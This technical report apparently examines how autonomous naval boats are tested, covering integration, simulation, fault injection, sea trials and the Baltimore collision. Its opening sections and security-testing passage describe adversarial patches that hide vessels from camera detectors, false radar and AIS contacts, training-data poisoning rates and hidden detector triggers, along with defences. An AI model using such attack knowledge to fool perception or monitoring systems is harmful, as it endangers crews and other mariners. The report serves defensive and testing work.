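Several parts of the system could prevent this. Tracking software bridges short gaps by continuing to track a ship for a short time after it was last detected. If the patch hid the trawler in a random 29 per cent of frames, the chance of missing it in any given run of eight frames would be about 1 in 20,000. But Reifschneider's 29 per cent is a share of separate images, not of successive frames. A patch that works on one view of a ship may keep working as the boat approaches, in which case the tracker would have no earlier detection to work from.

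Radar could restore the full 800 m of warning, provided the software turns the boat for radar contacts that the camera has not confirmed. If designers require confirmation, perhaps to stop the boat turning for wave echoes, the camera's error can still keep it from turning in time. A runtime monitor could also act in time, but only if it had its own radar.

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) provide evidence that comparing sensors gives less protection when their detectors share a source. Their system raises or lowers its confidence in a contact according to whether camera, radar and AIS agree. They tested it on screenshots that Bauza had recorded at sea, using attacks designed to create false objects, and measured the average squared error in confidence, where zero means that the system dismissed every false object.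 When the attack affected only the camera's detector, comparing the sensors cut the error from 0.25 to zero. But all three detectors read a single combined screen image. When another attack altered that image to create false radar and AIS contacts together, the comparison cut the error only from 0.50 to 0.32.

These scores measure confidence, not a boat's movements, and none of the scored attacks hid a real ship, so the scores do not show that comparing sensors would have saved the patrol boat from the trawler.

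Some errors do no harm to navigation. A detector that mislabels a boat as a ferry has still found an obstacle, and Bauza would stop for either. The same mistake could matter a great deal to a vessel guarding a harbour, or to one whose software chooses manoeuvres according to the type of ship it detects.

### Defences and their limits

In adversarial training, developers add correctly labeled examples of attacks to the training images. *A Study of Adversarial AI techniques for Protecting Autonomous Ships* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that this effectively blocked two standard attacks on a ship-image classifier. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) used it on road scenes and improved a standard detection score by up to 21 points on one dataset and 12 on another. The Plymouth result was much weaker, as training with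 197 patches reduced the camera detector's error only from 0.25 to 0.20 and slightly lowered its normal accuracy.

These results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues tested patterns spread over the whole image, while the Plymouth team tested patches on a program that also had to locate the objects. But a good result against one kind of attack is little evidence of how a program will perform against another, and the attacker chooses which kind to use after the training is over.

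Comparing sensors covers more kinds of attack and adds little delay. In the Plymouth system it added about 0.18 seconds, during which a boat at 20 knots travels less than 2 m. The defence worked much less well against several false signals than against one. With one false AIS or radar contact, the error was zero. With three it was 0.51 (0.64 without the defence), and with five it was 0.44 (0.62 without). The rule can also penalise real objects. A kayak with no AIS and a faint radar echo can look much like a false object that only the camera reports.

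Physical disguise can defeat a check that only confirms that camera and radar both detect an object. According to Reifschneider, attackers in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage, and some attack boats have carried dummies that could pass for a crew. Reifschneider therefore compared each craft's apparent type with its movement, using simulated attacks added to recorded vessel tracks. A check on closing speed flagged 94 to 95 per cent of craft that looked like pleasure boats and headed straight for the target at 15 to 20 knots. An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them by approaching slowly or indirectly, but this takes at least half an hour from 6 nautical miles. Together, Reifschneider's checks also flagged 12.3 per cent of innocent encounters with pleasure boats, which would mean about 25 false alarms in 200 such encounters.

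Developers can guard against poisoning by keeping provenance records, which show where each picture and model came from and who has changed it. Walter and colleagues recommend storing a digital fingerprint of the training data to reveal tampering. A fingerprint only reveals changes made after it was recorded, so a dataset poisoned earlier will pass the check. A navy can ask for these records in a new contract but may be unable to get them for a detector it already owns.

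Input monitoring checks images for signs of attack. Walter and colleagues built a program to detect poisoned images in training data. It found 71 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned. At that rate, if an attacker slipped 100 poisoned images into a set of 20,000, 29 would remain, or about 0.15 per cent of the set. Research the team cites suggests that some attacks can succeed with less than 0.1 per cent of the set poisoned.

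For live images, software can compress each picture before it reaches the detector, which removes some of the fine patterns that attacks rely on. In the Plymouth tests, compression worked better than the sensor comparison against the attack on the combined image, with an error of 0.20 instead of 0.32, although its results varied more. But compression also removes small details, which may include distant boats, so a vessel protected against a rare attack could detect ordinary traffic later.

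For a converted vessel, the best investment is probably a radar whose contacts reach the collision-avoidance software without passing through the camera's detector, together with a rule that treats an unconfirmed contact as real until the boat is safely past. In the trawler example, this would restore the lost 600 m. But the boat would also turn to avoid more wave echoes, and an opponent could steer it with a few floating radar reflectors. The rule therefore needs a limit on how far such contacts can push the boat from its route before an operator checks them.

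## What integration tests can find before a vessel sails

A second radar or a runtime monitor makes a vessel safer only if it works properly with everything else aboard. Suppliers test their own products, but the whole vessel can still fail its tests even if every part passes.

Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail when connected. Suppose the patrol boat's autonomy software makes gentle turns by ordering a heading 1 degree to the right of the current one every second. It passed its supplier's tests on a simulated boat that follows every order. The boat's heading controller ignores differences of less than 2 degrees, to reduce wear on the steering gear, and it passed its own tests with orders of 10 degrees or more. When engineers connect the two, the controller ignores every order and the boat sails straight on towards the cargo ship.

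The 2-degree limit belonged in the interface document, but somebody has to know about a limit to write it down. Batista and colleagues found a similar limit on their catamaran only by probing a sealed control unit. Testing parts separately is still worthwhile, because a fault found on a supplier's bench is cheap to fix and easy to trace. Integration tests then run the parts together, usually in stages that replace more and more of the simulated vessel with the real one.

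### Interface conformance

A conformance test connects one product to a test program that stands in for the product it will work with. The program sends every message in the agreed interface, as well as damaged messages and out-of-range values, and checks the replies. The product passes if every reply has the right fields and units and arrives in the right order and on time. A full run may take only minutes, so a supplier can repeat it after every code change.

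Integration tests should give every field a different value, such as a true heading of 130 degrees, a magnetic heading of 118 and a course over the ground of 125. If the true and magnetic headings are both zero, a program that reads the wrong one will still pass. Similarly, a test latitude should be 31 degrees 50 minutes rather than exactly 31 degrees, so that the test can catch a program that misreads the minutes.

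Conformance tests find wrong units, missing acknowledgements and mismatched versions of a standard such as UMAA. They miss any misunderstanding shared by the programmers of the test and the product. They also miss the 2-degree fault, because an order to steer 091 is a valid message and the controller acknowledges it correctly.

### Software simulation

In a software simulation, the real autonomy program runs on ordinary computers and steers a simulated vessel. The simulator sends the program artificial sensor data, the program returns a heading and speed, the simulator moves the vessel, and the cycle repeats. A recording of a real voyage cannot replace this loop because, as Vasstein and colleagues note, recorded data provides no feedback. If the software turns earlier than the original crew did, the recording still shows the view from the crew's course.

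The main advantage of simulation is the number of situations a team can try, including ones that would be too dangerous at sea. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing*, about a project on fishing vessels, argues that "real-life testing will not cover the need for assurance alone". DNV is a classification society that develops such simulation tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but researchers outside DNV agree. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* describes a prototype that connects a simulator to autonomous navigation software, generates traffic and automatically checks compliance with the COLREGs. The project involved cooperation with Norway's defence research establishment.

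A vessel passes if it meets a set of scored requirements in every scenario. This stage finds poor manoeuvres, and it can find conflicts between two suppliers' programs if both run in the same simulation. It misses faults that depend on something the simulator leaves out. The simulated boat in the opening example had no 2-degree limit, so more runs would not have revealed the fault.

The ship's equipment suppliers could fill some of these gaps, but they may not want to release their code. Vasstein and colleagues describe the Open Simulation Platform, a joint effort by DNV, the technology company Kongsberg and two Norwegian research institutions, which lets suppliers contribute working models without revealing their contents. A steering supplier could include the 2-degree limit in such a model without disclosing it. The other engineers then have to trust that the model matches the unit in the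 ship, which it may no longer do after 20 years of repairs.

### Turning a collision rule into a score

A simulator can run far more encounters overnight than people can watch. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2022) presents a method for choosing which encounters to run and judging the results automatically. The team tried it on a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel.

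The first step is to write each requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. It gives exact meanings to phrases such as "always" and "at some point in the next 60 seconds". Each requirement then produces a number called its robustness, which is positive if the vessel met the requirement and negative if it did not. The size of the number shows how far the vessel was from the boundary between meeting the requirement and failing it.

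A simplified requirement for a give-way vessel in a crossing might be that it always stays at least 200 m from the other ship and turns at least 30 degrees to starboard within the first 60 seconds of the encounter.

distance score = (closest distance − 200) ÷ 200

turn score = (largest turn in the first 60 seconds − 30) ÷ 30

overall score = the lower of the two

The calculation uses the worst moment for "always", so the closest distance counts, and the best moment for "at some point", so the largest turn counts. Dividing by the limits puts metres and degrees on the same scale. A boat that turns 24 degrees and passes 260 m away scores 0.3 for distance and −0.2 for the turn. Its overall score is −0.2, so it fails. It kept a safe distance, but the officer on the other ship might not have noticed so small a turn.

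The limits in this example are invented, and the COLREGs do not supply any. The score therefore measures compliance with the test team's interpretation of the rules. If the software's programmers interpret the rules the same way, the test will not reveal a conflict with a vessel whose programmers chose different limits. Rule 17 is especially hard to score, because the test team has to calculate, for every pair of ships, when the stand-on vessel must act.

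A newer method calculates the score while the vessel is still moving. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes work by Krasowski and colleagues, who did this in simulation. Their monitor predicts the range of positions the vessel could reach, allowing for errors in the vessel model, and calculates upper and lower bounds on the score that hold with a stated probability. A lower bound below zero warns that the vessel may be about to break the rule.

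### Choosing the next scenario

The second part of the method selects the next scenario to simulate. Suppose the team varies the cargo ship's speed and its bearing from the patrol boat. After the first few runs, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score of every scenario the team has not yet run, based on the assumption that similar scenarios usually have similar scores. It also gives each estimate an uncertainty, which is larger the less the scenario resembles those already run.

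Torben and colleagues use these estimates to steer the search towards scenarios with a low score or a high uncertainty. A simple rule with this effect is to run the scenario with the lowest value of

estimated score − 2 × uncertainty

Suppose three scenarios remain. A has an estimate of 0.40 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which gives 0.30. B has 0.15 and 0.05, which gives 0.05. C has 0.35 and 0.25, which gives −0.15. The program runs C first, even though B has the lowest estimate, because C is the only one that could plausibly fail. The search ends when a run fails or when no remaining scenario could plausibly score below zero. If C scores 0.32, the program stops without running A or B.

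In the team's case study, this method produced a verdict in a feasible time and found failures that would have been hard to find by hand or by trying every combination. The team calls it promising, which seems fair for a demonstration on one system.

*Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* chooses its scenarios before running the software. It spreads them evenly over the possible range with a Sobol sequence, a number pattern that avoids large gaps, and then applies fixed rules to pick out the hazardous ones. A navy could compare competing suppliers fairly by giving them all the same set. However, the set may include few of the encounters that a particular program handles badly.

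The same program can do well in tests on random encounters and badly on encounters that an automated search picked for difficulty. A supplier could truthfully report either result, so an acceptance report should state how the team chose its scenarios.

The Gaussian process's main weakness is its assumption that similar scenarios have similar scores. Suppose the software treats a ship 10 degrees off the bow as head-on and one at 11 degrees as crossing. Two almost identical scenarios can then lead to different manoeuvres. A narrow band of failures could lie between two good scores, and the Gaussian process would predict good scores there too, with little uncertainty. With hand-written software, engineers can add runs on both sides of every threshold. They can't do this for a learned policy, which has no list of thresholds. The search also covers only the conditions the team varied, so if they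 varied only speed and bearing, good results don't show how the software performs in fog.

### Ten factors with three levels each

Suppose the team wants to vary ten factors: speed, load, wind, waves, visibility, traffic, radio link, satellite positioning, electrical power and the source of control. With three levels for each (for example calm, moderate and rough for the waves), the number of combinations is

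3¹⁰ = 59,049

Running 1,000 copies of a simulator at ten times normal speed would complete about 59,000 ten-minute encounters in about an hour. A test rig with real ship controllers can run only at normal speed, so one rig would need about 410 days.

Engineers can shorten the list with a covering array, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as a table in which every combination of levels for any chosen number of factors appears at least once. Ten factors with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 405 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) reports that the smallest array covering them all has 14 tests, which the rig could complete in 2 hours and 20 minutes.

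Those 14 tests cover every pair but leave out many combinations of three. Ten factors form 120 groups of three, with 27 combinations each, which makes 3,240. Each test covers 120, so

maximum share covered = (14 × 120) ÷ 3,240 ≈ 52 per cent

The team would therefore leave at least 48 per cent of the three-way combinations untested. One of these could be a lost radio link, jammed satellite positioning and a rough sea. The boat would then have to hold its position without data on where it is or how fast it is drifting.

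NIST reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, but warns that testing all pairs is not enough because many failures require more than two conditions. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*, a single value caused about 40 per cent of failures, a combination of two caused another 30 per cent, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90 per cent. If a vessel followed the same pattern, the 14 tests would trigger every fault caused by one or two values, about 70 per cent of the total, provided the chosen levels included those values. They would also trigger some of the others by chance.

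A vessel may well not follow the same pattern, because its behaviour depends on the order of events as well as their combination. A link failure just before a handover of control can have a different effect from one just after, but both count as the same test in the array. A sensible compromise is to run the 14 tests on the rig and try the three-way combinations in software, where runs take little effort.

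### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real autonomy computer and ship controllers to a simulated vessel and sea. The steering controller sends a rudder signal, and the simulator turns the simulated vessel and sends an artificial compass signal back to the controller. The system passes if the vessel stays within a set distance of its planned track and every order takes effect within a time limit.

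The 2-degree fault would appear in the first gentle turn. This stage also finds slow networks, unsynchronized clocks and limits on how fast a controller changes an order. Vasstein and colleagues call this stage a standard industry approach, but say autonomous systems have become too complex for it to be enough, partly because the hardware has to run in real time.

Testing the controllers against a simulator can miss faults elsewhere in the vessel. The camera software receives artificial pictures, the hull behaves as the simulator's designers expected, and the cables are new. Some laboratories also test with a physical model. Dietrich and colleagues used the testbed described in *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* to dock a scale-model vessel under a controller with safety guarantees. Real water exposes errors that a simulator can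 hide, but a model at most a few metres long does not have a patrol boat's momentum or steering gear.

In a conversion, the only surviving controller of the right type may be the one installed in the ship. The team can look for a second-hand controller, which may run a different software version, or bring the simulator aboard and connect it to the ship's own. Replacing the controller with a software imitation would be easier, but it would bring back the problem that this stage is meant to solve.

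### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately introducing failures, delays or false data to see how the system responds. Engineers can do it in software, but the hardware rig is better because real controllers often fail in odd ways. The system passes if it detects the fault within a set time, goes into a safe state, alerts the operator and recovers properly.

For example, the team could freeze the compass reading at 090 while the patrol boat turns to 130. The compass messages still arrive on time, and the compass still marks them as valid, so the steering controller calculates a 40-degree error that never shrinks. Under the steering rule given earlier, it holds about 14 degrees of rudder once the boat is turning at 3 degrees a second, and the boat goes round in circles. A good design would detect that the turn-rate sensor and the compass disagree. If detection takes five seconds,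 the boat turns another 15 degrees.

The towing accident at Channel Islands Harbor suggests another easy test. Engineers would put the boat in its towed state and send the orders that the state table does not allow in that state, such as an engine start. They should then repeat the test with the boat still in its remotely driven state, as if the crew had forgotten to change it. In the second test the boat will probably start its engine, which is correct for that state but dangerous on a towline.

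The number of tests grows quickly here too. If the team lists 40 faults and tries each in four operating states, it has 160 tests, which take about 13 hours at five minutes each. Testing every pair of faults in the same states takes 3,120 tests and 260 hours. A team short of time could test only the pairs that share a cause, such as a dip in voltage that restarts both the radio and the satellite receiver. Fault injection cannot cover a failure that nobody listed, and on a converted ship the retired crew may be the best people to help write the list.

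### Security testing

Security testers red-team the vessel, starting from the entry points identified by a threat analysis. They might plug a small computer into the navigation network, replay an old steering order, or try to reach the engine controls from the technicians' maintenance port. Random failures rarely combine in the worst possible way, but an attacker will look for that combination, so a low failure rate in fault injection is weak evidence that the vessel can withstand an attack.

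A pass is also harder to define. Some requirements are clear, such as "the boat refuses every unsigned steering order and records the attempt". The result for a broader requirement, such as "the testers did not gain control in two weeks", depends on the testers' skill and how much time they had. A two-week test by one person would probably have missed the attack that Lund and colleagues prepared for the Bergen trials, and a hostile state can spend far longer than they did.

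This stage finds known weaknesses, default passwords and forgotten connections. It is much less likely to find a hidden trigger in a detector that a supplier bought from somebody else, because the testers would have to guess which mark sets it off. The testers should use the rig for the most damaging attacks and then check the ship itself, since it may have a cable missing from the drawings.

### Trials alongside the pier

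The last tests before sailing use the complete vessel, moored, with its own wiring, antennas and machinery. The crew first disengages the propeller, then checks that an order for 10 degrees of starboard rudder moves the rudder 10 degrees to starboard, that the emergency stop works from every station, and that control passes correctly between people and software. Later they can engage the propeller at low power, with strong mooring lines and nobody near the stern.

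Pier trials find reversed wires, a radio that disturbs the compass when it transmits, and a mast that blocks a camera. They can also catch the mix-up between true and magnetic north. If the chart shows the pier running at 042 degrees true, the autonomy software gives the heading of the boat moored alongside as 030, and the local variation is 12 degrees east, the software is probably reporting a magnetic heading. The check takes a minute, and the boat can stay moored.

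The pier trial is more than a formality because it is the first test of the actual ship. For an old vessel with incomplete drawings, it may find more faults than any earlier stage. However, a moored vessel cannot turn, overshoot, pitch or meet another ship. Its engines also carry little load, so a cooling pump that would fail after three hours at full speed will seem to work normally.

### How much 150 clean encounters prove

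A vessel can pass all these tests and still fail occasionally. Suppose it handles 150 independent encounters without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.02

A vessel that fails in 2 per cent of encounters has about one chance in twenty of completing 150 encounters without a failure. If it met 1,000 ships a year, it would fail about 20 times. The true rate could also be far lower than 2 per cent, but 150 encounters are too few to show it. To lower the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate to one in 1,000, the vessel would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

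The Sentinel trial, with nearly 150 avoidance manoeuvres, was on about this scale. But the calculation assumes that encounters are independent, and at sea they are not. Ten encounters in one afternoon share the same light and waves, and perhaps the same fishing fleet. One manoeuvre can also create the next encounter by turning the boat towards another ship. If the software copes with the first fishing boat in calm weather, it will probably cope with the next nine, so those add little information.

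Statisticians can allow for this with an approximate formula:

effective number = total ÷ [1 + (group size − 1) × correlation]

If the 150 encounters fall into ten groups of 15, one for each day, and the correlation within a group is 0.2, the effective number of independent encounters is 150 ÷ 3.8, or about 39. The upper bound then rises from 2 per cent to about 7. If the encounters within each day were all effectively the same test, the vessel would have passed only ten tests, and the bound would be 26 per cent. Nobody can measure the correlation well from a record without failures, so a careful team would report results for several plausible values.

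Simulated encounters can be independent, because a computer can draw each one at random, and running 3,000 of them takes little effort. However, the resulting bound applies only to the simulated vessel, and all 3,000 runs contain the same errors in the hull model. A team also cannot use encounters from an automated search in this calculation, because the search is designed to select difficult ones.

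### The US Navy's test ship and digital tools

GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026, GAO-26-108781) examines how the US Navy tests new ships and what equipment it uses. The nine shipbuilding programmes reviewed include no uncrewed vessels, and the review did not focus on cybersecurity testing. With one exception, its evidence about autonomy is therefore indirect.

The Navy's self-defense test ship is a former destroyer that operators control remotely so that the Navy can test missile defences with nobody aboard. It has nearly 50 years of service and is the last of its class. Maintenance officials told GAO of persistent communication errors between the ship's control console and its steering that left operators with only partial control of the steering. A Navy official said that an upgrade was planned and that procedures exist to retake control before the ship is in danger. The console is ageing,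 so tests when it was installed might not have revealed the problem. Older vessels with added controls therefore need periodic retesting even if their software hasn't changed.

The Navy's digital tools are uneven. One computer model took decades of steady funding and data collection, but test officials said it had cut the number of live tests by at least half and saved millions of dollars. Elsewhere, test centres were not digitally connected. Staff travelled across the country to finish tests, sometimes found that nobody had prepared the equipment, and sent data on hard drives. Officials from seven programmes said they had no single authoritative source of test data.

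GAO attributes much of this to funding. Each programme pays for its own tools and has no reason to spend more on tools that others could use. This would especially affect conversions, because a good simulator of a converted ship needs data from the original shipbuilding programme, which may have ended 20 years earlier.

GAO made three recommendations. The Navy accepted the one for a cohesive plan to invest in digital test infrastructure, and partly accepted another, to decide how it will keep the capability that the test ship provides. It rejected the third, to ensure that fleet organisations consistently take part in planning tests, saying that other offices already represent them. It did say it would encourage programmes to invite them. GAO seems right to persist, because the sailors who run a ship know which equipment needs watching, and a test plan written without them is likely to leave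 it out.

In 2022, GAO found that Navy programmes had not invested early enough in the digital infrastructure needed to develop, test and operate autonomous vessels. It recommended that the Navy give Congress a full cost estimate. The Navy agreed, but by January 2026 it had still not provided one.

### Retesting after an update

Every test result comes from a specific configuration of software, settings, disabled functions and supervision. When any of these changes, engineers have to decide which results still apply.

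For hand-written software, testers can trace which functions use the changed code. A change to how long the software waits before accepting a radar contact, for example, can affect every avoidance manoeuvre, but it should not affect an emergency stop with its own receiver and relay. Testers then repeat the stored tests that involve the affected functions, including every scenario that an earlier version failed. They also need a new scenario search, because the previous one targeted the old version's weaknesses.

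Retraining a learned component can change its behaviour on any kind of input, even if the developers only added pictures of one type of ship. An average score can hide this. Suppose the old detector finds the vessel in 9,500 of 10,000 test images and the new one finds it in 9,600. The new version may have found the vessel in 400 images where the old one missed it, and missed it in 300 where the old one found it. If most of those 300 show small boats against a low sun, the update has made the patrol boat more dangerous in those conditions. Developers should compare the versions image by image and set a separate limit on new misses for each important group of images.

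Changes on the ship's side matter just as much. A new steering controller that ignores differences of less than 3 degrees instead of 2 could prevent a turn that used to work, even though the autonomy supplier has changed nothing. The two suppliers therefore need to tell each other about updates that seem purely internal.

In principle, an update also resets the count of clean encounters to zero. Developers can reasonably object when the change is small and isolated, such as a new colour on the operator's display, but the objection is much weaker for a retrained detector. A boat that gets new software every month will never collect 3,000 encounters at sea with one version, so evidence about rare failures has to come mainly from simulation, with sea trials to check the simulator. Less frequent updates would allow longer records but leave known faults aboard for longer.

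Retesting also requires the old test equipment. Vasstein and colleagues note that Unity, whose game engine some maritime simulators use, closed its cloud simulation service in December 2023, and users lost access to the systems they had hosted there. A navy that expects to keep a vessel for 20 years should hold its own copy of the simulator and any software the simulator depends on.

The table below lists the stages that can reveal each type of fault and a common way for the fault to escape them. A team can use it to help decide which stages to repeat after a change.

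| Type of fault | Stages that can find it | How it can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong message format or unit | Interface conformance; pier trials | The test's programmer misread the interface in the same way |
| True heading confused with magnetic | Interface conformance with distinct values; pier trials | Every test uses a place where the two are nearly equal |
| Late or missing orders | Hardware-in-the-loop; fault injection | The network carries more traffic at sea than on the rig |
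| Undocumented limit in the ship's controls | Hardware-in-the-loop | The rig has a different version of the controller |
| Unclear control authority | Fault injection; pier trials | Somebody leaves the boat in the wrong state |
| Poor choice of manoeuvre | Software simulation with scenario search | The fault depends on a condition that nobody varied |
| Learned steering that does not suit the hull | Software simulation and hardware-in-the-loop, with an accurate hull model | The hull model is out of date |
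| Vessel missed by the camera | Software simulation with varied images; pier trials for blocked views | Spray, glare and movement differ at sea |
| Failure to coordinate | Software simulation with every supplier's program | A supplier will not share its program |
| Forged orders or sensor data | Security testing; fault injection for simple cases | The attacker has more time than the testers |
| Hidden trigger in a detector | Security testing, occasionally | No test image contains the trigger |
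| Worn machinery or damaged wiring | Pier trials | The fault appears only under heat, vibration or heavy load |

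## What sea trials show, and the risks they create

Pier tests cannot show how a boat steers with waves coming from behind, and a simulator can show it only for the waves its designers included. Near the crest of a wave 8 feet (2.4 m) high with a period of six seconds, the surface water moves forward with the wave at about 1.3 m/s. If the patrol boat is making 12 knots (6.2 m/s) in the same direction, water flows past its rudder at only 4.9 m/s. Rudder force grows with the square of that speed, so it falls to a little over 60 per cent of its usual value just as the wave pushes the stern sideways. A heading controller tuned in calm water may order too little rudder and let the boat swing broadside to the waves.

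Some faults also take days to develop. Salt builds up on a camera housing, weed clogs a cooling intake, and a computer cabinet that stayed cool for an hour at the pier overheats on the second afternoon. Sea trials also involve other people's boats, and a yacht may turn across the patrol boat's bow because its skipper has seen a gust coming.

### Why a result belongs to its test configuration

A trial result holds only for the configuration tested, including settings such as speed. For example, a boat that starts to avoid a stationary vessel at a range of 200 m has about 65 seconds before reaching it at 6 knots, but only 19 seconds at 20 knots. A good record at the lower speed is therefore weak evidence of how the boat will perform at the higher one, even with the same software.

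Supervision is easy to overlook because a success rate does not show how much of the success came from people. From April to November 2026, the US Coast Guard evaluated six wind-powered Saildrone craft on the Great Lakes. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) describes them as autonomous vessels, but reports that people in control centres across three time zones piloted all of them remotely, day and night. The eight-month evaluation can therefore provide good evidence about the hulls, the radio links and the pilots' working arrangements, but not about whether the boats would keep clear of a yacht without a pilot.

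### The Baltimore collision

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot uncrewed boat struck a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The boat, VICAR 602, was a GARC, which an operator can steer by handheld radio or laptop or leave to its software. According to the Coast Guard's investigation, it was following a loop at six knots on a 72-hour endurance test. Such a test mainly checks whether the engine, power supply and steering keep working.

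A crew supervised the test from an observation boat. The boat was inside the area where the GARC's collision avoidance detects obstacles, and the software would have tried to avoid it, so the test team switched collision avoidance off.

This left the people on the observation boat to keep watch for the GARC. The watch should have had three people, but the team had cut it to two. The test was also not at the location the team had originally planned.

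Rowers face backwards and have to turn round to see where they are going. The rower jumped into the river moments before the GARC hit and split the scull, which was a total loss. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the observation boat was just north of the collision site and that investigators identified five key contributing factors.

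The smaller watch mattered because supervisors need time to act. If they take 10 seconds to notice a scull and send a stop order, and the GARC takes another 10 seconds and 20 m to stop, the GARC covers about 51 m in all. A scull coming the other way at 5 knots covers another 51 m in that time, so the supervisors have to start reacting when the two are more than 100 m apart. Three people can split the jobs of driving the observation boat, watching the GARC and watching the water around it, but with only two aboard, one person has to do two of these jobs.

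The unplanned location probably made the task harder, because a team that chooses its test area in advance can find out when the local rowing club trains and test at other times.

### A disabled function is neither tested nor available

A team may need to disable a function during a trial, but the trial then provides no evidence about that function, and the function cannot protect anyone the vessel meets. VICAR 602 ran with its collision avoidance disabled, so the run would have provided no evidence about it even if the boat had completed all 72 hours without an accident.

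Engineers can run such a test in other ways. The observation boat can stay outside the detection area, where its crew has a poorer view. Engineers can make the software ignore only the observation boat, perhaps by its AIS identity, although the software might then also ignore a scull close beside it. With that boat filtered out, collision avoidance can also run without control of the rudder and sound an alarm whenever it would have ordered a turn. The alarms would warn the supervisors and leave a record of what the software detected and when.

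If none of these is practical, somebody has to do the disabled function's job, and the test plan should name that person and require the run to stop if they are absent. In Baltimore, people were substituting for collision avoidance, so cutting the watch weakened the main remaining protection. The cut may have looked like a small staffing change to anyone not thinking about the software.

Tests of other functions have the same problem. If engineers disable the lost-link behaviour so that brief radio failures don't interrupt a speed trial, a longer failure leaves the boat running at full speed with no instructions. If they turn off the minimum-depth limit to test a sonar close to shore, the boat can run aground. Disabling fewer functions at once makes it easier to find enough people to cover for them.

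The Coast Guard published its findings of concern, a type of safety warning for the industry, in January 2026, 17 months after the collision. By then, the towing accident of June 2025 and the July 2025 collision between two uncrewed boats had happened. The Navy and its suppliers may have learned the lessons privately much sooner, but other operators had to wait for the published findings.

Maritime Professional's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* reports that the Coast Guard also "strongly recommends" that operators notify the captain of the port, the officer responsible for safety in a harbour, as early as practicable before operations begin. It wants them to contact the nearest Coast Guard command centre too, and provide the information listed in its guidance on uncrewed vessels. The recommendation works best when the operator already knows where the test will take place.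 A captain of the port who had heard about the Baltimore test in time could have suggested a different stretch of water.

### Who sets the standard

Switching on collision avoidance might not have saved the scull. The GARC's software supposedly complied with the COLREGs, but the investigation found no standard behind that claim. Without one, "compliant" could mean anything from avoiding a large ship in ten daylight crossings to avoiding vessels of every size in thousands of encounters. A scull is hard to detect because it is narrow, sits low in the water and is unlikely to carry AIS.

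The COLREGs apply to naval vessels. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and any other suitable means. But the rules do not include a test for software, such as the distance at which a camera must detect a rower.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous ships in 2026. The code is voluntary for now and applies to cargo ships covered by the main international convention on safety at sea, which generally excludes warships and cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage. A 16-foot naval boat is outside the convention on both counts. A navy could still use the code's requirements in its own contracts.

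In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing in programmes that the Pentagon's test director oversees. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. For major programmes, the director must approve the test plan before testing begins.

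These requirements would help determine whether a finished vessel is ready for the fleet, but they are less useful for an endurance run on a public river, which usually comes much earlier. Developers are most likely to have functions switched off at that stage, so early trials may need more supervision than later ones.

### HII's Watcher craft

Recent US trials have had more demanding aims than the Baltimore run, but public accounts contain few of the details needed to judge the results.

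HII delivered two small uncrewed boats called Watcher, built with MetalCraft Marine, and tested them at sea in December 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit had ordered them for the US Marine Corps. In a press release published by Seapower Magazine in August 2026, HII quotes a memorandum in which the unit says Watcher demonstrated its suitability for a demanding mission. The boat has to travel hundreds of miles autonomously, loiter while watching for threats, and then sprint to intercept a manoeuvring, uncooperative vessel.

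According to HII, the memorandum also concludes that the project achieved its key technical goals and success metrics. The release does not give the metrics, so it is unclear how many interceptions the boats attempted, how many succeeded and whether anyone took control during one. The Defense Innovation Unit's judgement carries more weight than HII's own claims, but readers see only the parts HII chose to quote.

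The test configuration is also unusually important for this mission, because an intercepting boat has to approach its target closely and collision avoidance normally keeps the two apart. Engineers could reduce the safe distance for the target alone, reduce it for every vessel, or switch collision avoidance off during the sprint. A successful interception would look much the same in all three cases, but a nearby fishing boat would be in much more danger in the second and third.

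A success memorandum can lead to production quickly. According to a U.S. Navy account of an earlier project, sUSV Next, a small prototype completed assessments of its seakeeping and single-boat autonomy. The Defense Innovation Unit issued its memorandum in November 2024, and the Navy approved and began production in January 2025. The prototype was also meant to cooperate with other boats, which a single-boat assessment does not cover. The Defense Innovation Unit bought eight more prototypes to support work on controlling mixed groups of uncrewed vessels.

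### Seven companies and a 26-hour run

The Navy's Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel trials have a clearer pass mark. In May 2026, the U.S. Navy (2026) named seven companies for the first phase of tests at sea. Richards writes in *Prototype Warfare*, an essay for the Center for International Maritime Security, that the Navy chose them from roughly two dozen contenders.

The tests covered perception, navigation under the COLREGs and a long mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. Chris Miller, the Navy's acting manager for robotic and autonomous systems, said the long mission required each vessel to run for roughly 26 hours and cover more than 360 nautical miles with only one input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*.

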